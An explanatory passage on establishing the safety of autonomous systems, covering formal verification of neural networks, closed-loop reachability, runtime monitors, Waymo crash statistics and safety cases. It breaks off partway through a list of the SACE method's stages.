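A conditional certificate is only as reliable as the guarantees in it. The strongest way to establish those guarantees is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a precisely stated requirement. The RSS proof is an example, but it assumes that the car brakes when the rule requires it. If a trained network decides when to brake, the proof has to cover the network too.

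Engineers can try to prove properties of the network alone, of the network together with the machine it steers, or of a separate layer of decision logic that acts on the network's output. These proofs are easy to confuse. For instance, an aircraft's network may pass every check on its advice and still steer the aircraft into a collision.

### How a verifier bounds a network

A test tries one input at a time, whereas a verifier has to cover every input in a region at once. It does this by bound propagation, calculating layer by layer how large or small each neuron's output could be. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

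Suppose a two-neuron network computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and y must never exceed 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so simple interval bounds give y ≤ 2. This bound is correct but too loose to show whether y can exceed 1.5. It is loose because it treats the neurons as independent, although x and −x cannot both be positive.

The verifier can then split the problem into cases. If x is positive or zero, the second neuron gives zero and y = x. If x is negative, the first gives zero and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, so the requirement holds.

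Splitting a neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers therefore first tighten the bounds by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. For inputs between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, so y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1. The x terms cancel, which gives the exact answer without splitting. In larger networks the bounds are looser, and the verifier splits cases where they are too loose for a proof.

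A run ends with a proof, with a counterexample (an input that breaks the requirement), or with no answer when time runs out.

### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

Much of this research has focused on one set of small networks, built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second, ACAS Xu advises the aircraft to carry on or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees a second. Its designers calculated the advice beforehand and stored it in a very large table, which researchers later compressed about a thousandfold by training networks to imitate it. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes the result as 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons.

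A network that imitates the table may give strange advice in situations between the table's entries. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier that extended a standard algorithm for linear inequalities to handle ReLUs, splitting a neuron into cases only when necessary. They checked ten properties of the networks. One was that the system will command a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

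Verifiers have improved greatly since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three verifiers settled all 186 pairings of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per pairing. They proved the property in 139 pairings and found counterexamples in the other 47, so a quarter of the properties are false for these networks and no better verifier could prove them. A deliberately simple entry that propagated bounds without splitting cases proved only 54 of the 139.

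### What verifiers managed in 2026

The competition's main track had 3,373 questions in 24 groups, up from the 16 that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with case-splitting on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 questions, or 94%, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, write it over two months. The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from Vibecheck.

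The winner's results varied a good deal between groups:

| Networks | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifiers trained to be provable | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
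| Traffic-sign readers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The winner's overall share somewhat overstates its performance, because nearly a third of the questions concerned tiny networks that classify sentences, and it settled all of those. Without those questions, its share falls to 91%.

Large networks can sometimes be verified, as the 138-million-parameter classifier shows. The difficulty also depends on the type of network and the range of inputs. Researchers made vision transformers manageable by cutting them down to two or three layers, and these small versions classified only about 60% of test images correctly. The winning verifier still left 77 of the 200 transformer questions unresolved. Its own developers had set these questions and left out any that a simpler method could easily prove.

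The traffic-sign networks had to give the same answer when every pixel could change by a small amount, from 1 to 15 brightness levels. The best of the three networks read 96% of German test signs correctly, but no verifier proved that the answer would stay the same in any of the 45 cases. The winning verifier found a change that altered the answer in 36 of them.

Developers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but this can make the network less accurate. One classifier, trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 2 parts in 255, was right on 84% of test images, and a verifier could prove its answers both correct and robust on 66%. When researchers trained the same design to withstand changes four times as large, these figures fell to 57% and 35%.

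### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers are software and have bugs. In one verification competition, the organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-place entry and one from the winner. Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is discovered only if somebody else finds a counterexample.

An entry called ACT, for example, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, far more than the winner. Those proofs may have been correct, but the test could hardly expose a false one because the people who set the questions had removed most of those with counterexamples. The organisers also marked ten of ACT's answers to other questions as incorrect or unsupported.

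Many verifiers analyze a network as if its arithmetic were exact, but a real network rounds its numbers at every step. Because of this rounding, a network whose output is close to the limit set by a requirement may pass on one computer and fail on another. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### From good advice to a safe flight

Each ACAS Xu property concerns a single run of a network. Proving that the system commands a turn doesn't prove that the turn avoids a collision, which depends on how the aircraft moves and what the system advises a second later. Engineers call this larger problem closed-loop verification, because the network's output changes the aircraft's position, which changes the network's next input.

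Bak and Tran worked backwards from near collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have lost their vertical separation. They added a step that rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before the network runs, so that the network has a finite number of possible inputs. They then traced back, second by second, which situations could lead to a near collision. If they reached a situation in which the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, the system had failed to prevent a near collision in a new encounter.

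The proof failed even though the analysis assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that responded immediately to commands, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. With finer rounding, the analysis found encounters in which the original networks, without any rounding, also allowed a near collision. These networks were an early prototype, so the result doesn't show that collision avoidance systems are unsafe in general, but it shows how little the single-run properties had guaranteed.

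Bak and Tran proved the rounded version safe under a tighter limit on the aircraft's own speed. The proof checks positions only once a second, so an intruder flying at 1,200 feet a second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between two checks. They say known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

### Why reachable sets swell

Most closed-loop verifiers work forwards from the set of all possible starting states. They bound the network's commands over that set, calculate every state the machine could be in after one control period, enclose the result in a simple shape, and repeat. If none of the resulting sets contains a forbidden state, the system is safe for the time covered.

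The enclosing shape includes some states that the machine can never reach, and each step of the calculation carries these forward and adds more. Suppose a controller corrects an error x, initially between −1 and 1, by commanding a change of −0.5x. The true error halves at every step. A verifier that bounds the error and the command separately adds the command's range, −0.5 to 0.5, to the error's range, so it puts the new error between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, the calculated bound is 58, although the true error is at most 0.001.

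Better verifiers avoid this mistake by keeping track of how the command depends on the error. They still have to approximate curved relationships, and the small errors this introduces build up. This effect appeared in the 2026 round of the annual friendly contest for such tools, in which four tools attempted 12 problems (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). In a problem about one spacecraft docking with another, simulations looked stable, but one tool's reachable set "explodes over time", and no tool could verify the full problem.

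For one cruise-control network with five layers of 20 neurons, all four tools produced a proof within about three seconds. The car starts at about 30 m/s, at least 79 m behind a slightly faster car that then brakes at about 2 m/s². The proof shows that for the next five seconds, the gap stays at least 10 m plus the distance the car travels in 1.4 seconds. The lead car is still moving at about 23 m/s at that point, and the proof doesn't cover what happens next, whereas the RSS proof has no time limit.

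Splitting the starting states into smaller sets reduces the error but makes the proof take longer. One tool divided a drone's starting states into 1,024 pieces and took nearly an hour to prove that the drone would settle at the right height. Another tool could prove this only after its developers made the starting range a hundred times narrower in every direction.

Training also affects how long verification takes. For a robot that had to avoid an obstacle, one tool took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one whose training had allowed for uncertainty about the robot's state. But every controller in the contest had at most a thousand neurons, and Sasaki and colleagues found that the set of solved problems was essentially the same as in 2025. Closed-loop proof is therefore far from covering the large models that drive robotaxis.

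### Proving what an agent chooses

Investigators may also need to know why a system acted, because the same action can call for different remedies depending on its cause. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that breaks the speed limit. The car may have the wrong limit stored, or its software may have judged speeding the only way to avoid an accident.

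Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and other computer scientists have developed a way to check an autonomous system's reasons for its choices. They assign the high-level choices to a rational agent, a program built from explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. Here, a belief is a statement the program currently stores as true, such as "the lane is blocked", and an intention is a goal it is acting on. One of the agent's plans might be to change lanes if it believes that its own lane is blocked and the next one is clear. Conventional control software steers the vehicle, and a learned perception system can supply the beliefs.

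A model checker runs the agent's program through every combination of beliefs that perception might supply. Ten yes-or-no beliefs make 1,024 combinations for one decision and about a billion sequences over three decisions, though the checker can merge sequences that leave the agent in the same state. The search is feasible because the agent receives a few yes-or-no beliefs instead of raw camera images.

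Researchers have used this method to prove that whenever a simulated rescue robot believes it can leave an area, it also believes either that it has found a person or that the area is empty. The robot may be wrong that the area is empty if someone is lying under rubble. Nobody can prove that a satellite will never drift off its path, but the checker can show that once the satellite believes it has drifted, it will form an intention to return. In one such check, a failed proof exposed a bug that could make the satellite try to move to two places at once.

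These proofs cover what the agent chooses given its beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are true. Even if engineers had proved that the Cruise robotaxi would never choose to move while it believed a person was underneath, it could have dragged the pedestrian without breaking that rule, because its software had recorded a side impact and no trapped person.

A stricter rule would forbid it to move after a collision unless it had positive evidence that nobody was underneath. That rule would have kept it still, provided its designers did not count a failure to detect anyone as evidence. Proving that a system follows the stricter rule is no harder, but someone has to think of the rule first.

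*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) recommends that safety-critical systems use explicit logic for high-level decisions and learned components for tasks such as vision that are hard to express as rules. The drawback is that people have to write the rules. Large driving models like Waymo's instead produce both predictions and driving actions, so they may contain no separate decision-making agent to check. Developers have to decide early whether they want to be able to prove properties of the system's decisions.

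### Staying within the proved limits

Every proof depends on conditions, and a runtime monitor can check some of them while the system operates. For the cruise-control network, it could check that both cars started at speeds within the proved range, that the lead car is braking no harder than the proof allows, and that the network issues a new command every tenth of a second. If the lead car exceeds that braking limit, for example by braking at 5 m/s², the proof no longer applies and a simple emergency brake can take over.

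The proof for the emergency brake has to allow for the monitor's delay. If the monitor takes half a second to confirm the harder braking, a car moving at 30 m/s travels 15 m in that time.

Monitors also help with what Luckcuck calls the reality gap, the difference between the designers' model of the surroundings and the real world. If the brakes slow the car less than the model predicts, a monitor can detect this within moments. But a monitor can only check what it can measure, so one that relies on the same camera as the network will not detect a pedestrian the camera missed.

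### No formula for a pedestrian

To prove that a pedestrian detector is correct, someone would have to define, in terms of pixel values, exactly which images contain a pedestrian. Nobody can write that definition, which would have to include images of a person in a wheelchair, a child half hidden by a van and someone carrying a mattress, but exclude an image of a life-size poster of a runner. Such a definition would itself be a detector, so there would hardly be any need to train a network.

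This is the most serious objection to formally verifying learning systems, and nobody has a complete answer to it for perception. Existing methods replace the missing definition with something narrower.

A robustness property requires the network's answer for a human-labelled image to stay the same when the image changes slightly. The object detector in the competition takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels, but with 256 brightness levels for each colour, about 10¹⁹⁵⁰⁰ images are possible. Each of the 72 questions about the detector covers only small changes to one of these images. A network can also be robust without being correct. For example, one that always answers "no pedestrian" is perfectly robust but misses every pedestrian.

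Small pixel changes are also a poor model of what happens on a road, where a car moves and shadows shift. Another group of questions in the competition allowed the camera to move. The winner settled 99 of the 100, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Some researchers use a second network to generate camera images from a few numbers, such as the distance to a vehicle ahead. A verifier can then treat both networks as one and check whether the perceived distance always agrees with the distance given to the generator. The winning verifier in a competition settled 20 of 21 such problems. This method covers far more realistic changes than altering pixels one by one, but the proof applies only to images that the generator can produce, which might not include, for example, a van in fog.

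### Contracts between perception and planning

Engineers can also leave the definition out of the proof by writing a contract between perception and planning. Suppose the contract requires the perception system to report any person in the car's path within 0.3 seconds of the person coming within 16 m, with a position error of at most half a metre. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 3 m in that time and needs another 12.5 m to stop when braking at 4 m/s². Adding the half-metre error gives 16 m. Engineers can therefore prove the planner safe for a stationary person without referring to pixels.

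With the contract, the hard part is showing that the guarantee holds, which developers have to support with tests. But the contract defines what they need to measure, which is how often the system misses a person within 16 m for longer than 0.3 seconds. Errors about people 100 m away do not count. The guarantee can also cover any solid object above a certain size in the car's path, rather than only pedestrians. The car will then stop for the person with the mattress however the network classifies them.

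### Searching for failures

Simulation avoids the problem of definition in another way. The simulator records where it places each pedestrian, so comparing the detector's output with that record shows which ones it missed. A search program then varies the scene to provoke failures, as CARS did with its simulated opponent.

The 2026 contest for closed-loop verification tools included a search for failures in a network that flew a simple simulated aircraft without cameras. The network had learned by copying another controller, and it was supposed to limit the aircraft's tilt and sideways drift for two seconds. When one tool started the simulation with every variable at its highest permitted value, the aircraft broke the limits within 0.7 seconds. All three tools that tried the problem found a failure. Because a simulation can be inaccurate, two of them also calculated guaranteed bounds around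 the failing flight.

A failure still needs interpretation. In another problem, an aircraft was descending towards an intruder about 130 feet below, and a system related to ACAS Xu had to keep them more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. The tools found failures when the aircraft was descending at 28.5 feet a second, but no network could have passed at that rate. Even if the pilot had pulled up at once, as hard as the model allows, the gap would have shrunk to 97 feet or less within two seconds. The aircraft were also still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally, so breaking the requirement did not amount to a near collision.

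Even crude simulations can be useful. Luckcuck cites a study in which 32 of the 33 bugs that had appeared when a robot was tested outdoors also appeared in a low-fidelity simulation. However, engineers already knew about those bugs. A search that finds no bugs proves only that the scenes it tested were safe.

### After retraining

A proof about a network applies to only one set of weights. Suppose retraining changes the small network at the start of this section to y = 1.6 × ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its output can now reach 1.6, which exceeds the limit of 1.5. If the new weight were 1.2 instead of 1.6, the requirement would still hold, but the old proof would not show it. Either way, the developer has to run the verifier again.

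That would take at most six hours for ACAS Xu under the competition's time limits. The time needed for other networks is hard to predict. One group of competition questions contained networks that researchers had rewritten to make proofs harder without changing any output. A retrained network that behaves almost exactly like the old one may therefore take much longer to verify, or the verifier may fail to reach an answer.

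Some verifiers can now prove a property for a range of weights, so small updates within that range need no new proof. The competition's new format for writing requirements can also refer to several networks at once. A developer could use it to check whether a new release ever gives a substantially different answer from the old one, which may be easier to prove than correctness.

A proof that does not depend on a network's weights still holds after retraining. For example, a safety filter's guarantee holds whichever network proposes the actions, as long as the filter's own model and measurements are right. The proof about a rational agent also holds for a new perception network that supplies the same kinds of belief, but the developer has to test again whether that network meets its contract to detect people in time.

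## What crash statistics can show

A proof about a car covers only what its model includes. Crash statistics can, in principle, also capture harm from hazards that nobody modelled, because they count every crash whatever its cause. Statistical evidence of safety compares the number of harmful events with the amount of use, usually as events per million miles for cars. The worst events are rare, so counting them takes a great many miles.

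### The rule of three

Suppose a car has injury crashes at a constant rate of r per mile, each independent of the others. The chance that it drives n miles without one is e^(−rn), which is about 5% when rn = 3. After n miles without an injury crash, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 3/n, a bound known as the rule of three. For a million miles, the bound is 3 per million, even if the car could never crash. That is only a little lower than the 3.77 per million that Waymo calculates for human drivers in its cities.

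Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the required distance was 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

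Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who devised RSS, set a much harder target of one death per billion hours of driving. At 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, and driving that far without a death would give only 63% confidence that the target had been met. The rule of three requires 90 billion miles for 95% confidence. They added that a developer would have to start again after every change to the software, since the new version might drive differently.

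### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND estimate. Waymo publishes how many fewer crashes they had than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, whoever was at fault. Its percentages and differences imply these counts:

| Crashes with | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
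|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's count. A fleet that has three serious crashes might have a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance, which is 1% to 15% of the human figure of 58. The calculation treats crashes as independent and the human figure as exact.

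Crash figures are stronger evidence in some cities than in others. In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars had no serious crashes where human drivers would have had about ten. At the human rate, the chance of having none is less than one in 20,000. In Atlanta, according to Waymo (2026), its cars had no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles up to March, but the expected number at the human rate was only 1.2, so human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time.

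The count of three serious crashes may still rise, because Waymo includes a crash only after it has a police report confirming the injury. The count was also three at the end of 2025, so Waymo added none over the next 100 million miles. At its earlier rate, one or two more would have been normal. Luck or late police reports could explain the difference. Two late additions would lower the reduction in serious crashes from 95% to 91%.

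### Building the human benchmark

The expected figures come from police crash records and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles on surface streets and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as those drivers, but comparing it with one crash per 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous.

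Two adjustments then raise the benchmark. Robotaxis drive mostly in dense areas, where people crash more, so Waymo weights the human crash rate by how much its cars drive in each cell of about half a square mile. Introducing this method in 2024 raised the benchmark by 18% to 29%, depending on the type of crash, according to Waymo's release notes (2025). The second adjustment accounts for crashes not reported to police and applies only to the figure for all injuries. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so this adjustment raises the human rate by 47%.

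Both adjustments are reasonable, but Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes is smaller without them. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction falls from 82% to 74%. Removing the weighting as well, at its 2024 value of 29%, lowers the reduction to about 66%. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments include no allowance for unreported crashes, so they probably understate how often human drivers have such crashes.

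### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. Reyes Law's *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, a page on a law firm's website, refers to three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars. According to the incident tracker Humanoid Liability, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco in January 2025, including an empty Waymo, and killed a 27-year-old man. That September, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car pulled into a parking lot. The rider fell in front of another car and died in hospital, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

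Waymo also counts three crashes in its whole category of serious injury or death. Either all three were fatal, or Waymo's count excludes some of the law firm's cases because of its rules or date range.

If three is the right number of fatal crashes, the interval for Waymo's rate runs from 0.2 to 3.2 per 100 million miles. RAND's figure of 1.09 is well inside that interval, so Waymo's rate could be anywhere from about a fifth of RAND's figure to about three times as high. The comparison is rough because RAND's figure counts deaths rather than vehicles involved and covers all US roads.

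Counting only deaths that a Waymo caused is more favourable to the company. If there have been none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. That only just matches the national rate, which includes deaths regardless of who caused them. So Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to show that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* cites an analysis by the journalist Kelsey Piper that puts Waymo's fatal crash rate at least 3.2 times lower than humans', a stronger claim than Waymo itself makes.

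Indirect evidence points towards fewer deaths. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put their software in a simulated car. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But every reconstructed crash involved a human failure, so the study could not reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

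### Who did the counting

The most common objection is that Waymo employees did the analysis. Quartz (2026) reports calls for more independent evaluation, and complaints that the cars drive only on mapped city roads and that there have been too few severe crashes to draw firm conclusions.

Waymo has limited control over its crash numbers. NHTSA requires it to report crashes, and anyone can download the list and check how Waymo classified each one. Two outside readers, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, did so in 2024. Partly because of their comments, Waymo began counting injuries of unknown severity, which added a few crashes to its total. Its researchers have also published their method and results in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Their largest study there, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles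 at intersections. Data from the 215 million miles since then show the same reduction but have not been peer reviewed.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reviewed the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the remaining 736 a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% met that standard, and 64 of those crashes involved a driverless Waymo.

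Over about 50 million miles, Waymo robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (rates from TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). The reduction was 68%, with an interval of 60% to 76% if chance is the only source of error. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

That agreement is strong evidence that Waymo did not get its result by choosing a favorable method. The study still relied on mileage that Waymo supplied voluntarily, and its lead author, Eric Teoh, had earlier worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such comparisons. The results also varied by city, with a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Waymo says that California police records miss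 many crashes without injuries, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. That may explain part of the San Francisco result, but the reduction in Los Angeles, also in California, was 71%.

At least one study reached the opposite conclusion. KFYI's *Study Shows Robo Taxis Are More Dangerous In NYC* (2026) reports that Hunter College and the group Open Plans found Waymo's cars more dangerous than New York's human-driven cabs, and links the finding to the few miles the cars had driven there. With so few miles, one or two crashes can change the rate a great deal. But taxi drivers are an appropriate comparison for a robotaxi, and Waymo's benchmark covers all drivers without separating out taxi drivers. Waymo says that no public source gives crashes and mileage for taxis across the outcomes it measures.

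### Which cities and which drivers

Waymo's injury rate varies little between its cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The benchmark rate for human drivers varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is therefore 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco but 65% below it in Los Angeles, and the overall reduction depends on where Waymo drives most. None of these cities gets much snow, so the data are weak evidence of how safe Waymo would be in a city that does.

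The human drivers in the benchmark include drunk and tired ones, and many drive old cars. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re tested whether newer cars explain the difference. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than human drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference. Nobody has made a similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because no one knows how many miles they drive.

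Robotaxis also travel empty part of the time, so there are fewer people on board to injure. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as injury crashes.

### When the software keeps changing

Waymo's 271 million miles combine many software releases, so the average can hide a poor one. For instance, a defect in how the cars behaved around stopped school buses affected only releases from 20 August 2025 until the 5 November release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo replies that researchers have long grouped different versions, and even different makers' products, when studying technologies such as automatic emergency braking.

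Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would have the count restart with every release. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so for some outcomes a restart is quite practical. The table shows how long its fleet would have to drive without an event for the upper bound to reach each rate:

| Rate to beat | Clean miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| Human injury crashes (3.77 per million miles) | 0.8 million | Under two days |
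| Human serious-injury crashes (0.21 per million miles) | 14 million | Under four weeks |
| US road deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | 275 million | 16 months |
| RSS target (one death per 30 billion miles) | 90 billion | Over 430 years |

A real fleet has some injury crashes, so the first figure would be a few days longer. The mileage argument therefore no longer holds for injuries, at least for a fleet of this size, but it still holds for deaths. Restarting the count for each release is also too strict, because a new release usually shares most of its behaviour with the last one. Even so, the fleet collects these miles after the release, with the public in and around the cars, so statistics can't show in advance that a release will be safe enough.

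### Other operators

Calculating a crash rate requires both crash counts and mileage. American companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo. Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI, but it redacts the descriptions of what happened. If its robotaxis had driven a million miles during the months without an injury crash, the upper bound on their rate would be 3 injury crashes per million miles, just below the human benchmark of 3.25 for Austin, where they operate.

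Zoox reported five injury crashes over the same months, some with a test driver on board. That count is hard to judge without the number of miles driven, because five injury crashes would be an excellent record over 20 million miles but a poor one over one million.

Baidu's Apollo Go service announced in February 2026 that it had driven over 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data to compare with that mileage. Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors take down posts about automated cars crashing. A failure in Wuhan in April became known because it was so widespread. Robotaxis stopped all over the city, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

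Delivery drones need a different unit, since the danger to people on the ground depends more on the number of flights and what lies beneath them than on distance. It is also less clear what human trip a drone replaces. If it replaces a five-mile drive to a shop, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers implies about 19 injury crashes per million trips. A million drone deliveries without an injury would put the drone's rate at no more than about 3 per million, well below that. If the drone instead replaces one stop on a van's round, that stop may add very little risk, and a million deliveries without an injury might not be enough to show that the drone is safer.

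### What the averages leave out

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco. The car stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Just over two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

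Waymo's statistics leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. Police data on human drivers leave out such crashes too, so the rule is fair, but it hides a type of harm that robotaxis may cause more often than people do. Understanding AI, relying largely on Waymo's own descriptions, reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Most of the Waymos' own possible mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. This fits Waymo's data, in which front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48%, compared with 96% for injury crashes at intersections.

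Averages can also miss a serious defect that has not yet hurt anyone. In June 2026, Waymo recalled all 3,871 of its robotaxis that could drive on freeways without a driver, because they might enter closed construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 such incidents on three days. One car drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix on 11 April, and five did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way.

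The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began installing new software on 16 June. The new version recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car if it may be in one. This was Waymo's second recall in just over a month, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo issued the first after an empty car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio.

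The recall report mentions no collisions, so the 13 entries did not affect Waymo's crash rate. Even if one entry in 50 injured a road worker, there would be a 77% chance of no injuries in 13 entries. The entries also came in batches, as would be expected of cars running the same software, but the intervals for Waymo's record assume that crashes are independent. If each of the seven cars on 18 May had seriously injured someone, Waymo's total would have risen from 3 to 10 in a day. The published comparison still would not have changed, because it excludes freeways.

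## Safety cases and permission to operate

A system builds up a crash record only once it is in use, so whoever permits its use has to decide on other grounds. Increasingly, they rely on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use. The developer writes it, and a regulator or independent assessor may review it. It can include proofs, simulations, safety filters and test mileage, but the developer has to explain what each contributes.

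### One branch of a safety case

A safety case consists of claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the car stops for pedestrians". An argument is the reasoning by which several narrower claims together establish a broader one. Evidence supports the narrowest claims, and assumptions are the conditions under which the reasoning holds.

Suppose a developer claims that its driverless car, travelling at up to 50 km/h on an unlit street at night, will stop for a pedestrian in its path. If the brakes act within 0.5 s and slow the car by 6 m/s², it needs 23 m to stop. The argument is that the car detects the person at 30 m and then reacts and brakes well enough:

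| Narrower claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors detect a person 30 m away | 3,000 night-time test approaches without a miss | The test pedestrians resemble real ones |
| The brakes act within 0.5 s | Timing tests and a proof about the planner | The computer is not overloaded |
| The car slows by at least 6 m/s² | Brake tests | The road is dry |

A good reviewer looks for conditions in which each row fails. On a wet road, where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 31 m to stop, so it must drive more slowly in the rain. This branch doesn't cover someone who steps out from behind a van 10 m ahead, so that scenario needs its own branch.

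The detection evidence is also weaker than it looks. By the rule of three, 3,000 approaches without a miss show with 95% confidence that the sensors miss fewer than one person in 1,000. If the fleet has 10,000 such encounters a day, that still allows up to ten misses a day. The developer could test the cameras and the lidar separately. If each misses fewer than one person in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person less than once in a million encounters, which for this fleet means less than once in 100 days. But the developer would also need evidence that the misses are independent, because dark clothing can make a person hard for both to detect.

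### The eight stages of SACE

The University of York publishes a method for building such arguments, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). It divides the work into eight stages, each with a template argument for the developer to fill in. Some examples below come from the guidance, and others continue the case of the night-time car.

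1. Define the operating context: what the system does by itself, where, and in which scenarios. A description of an office that lists "doors" but not their material would miss translucent ones, which a robot's lidar may not detect.
2. Identify the hazardous scenarios by examining each decision the system has to make.
3. Write a safe operating concept, a set of rules for the whole system. One such rule is a safe following distance, for which the developer has to record and check the assumed braking and friction values.
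4. Turn those rules into safety requirements for the sub-systems, such as a 30 m detection range for the sensors.
5. Justify the design, for example by explaining why the car has lidar as well as cameras.
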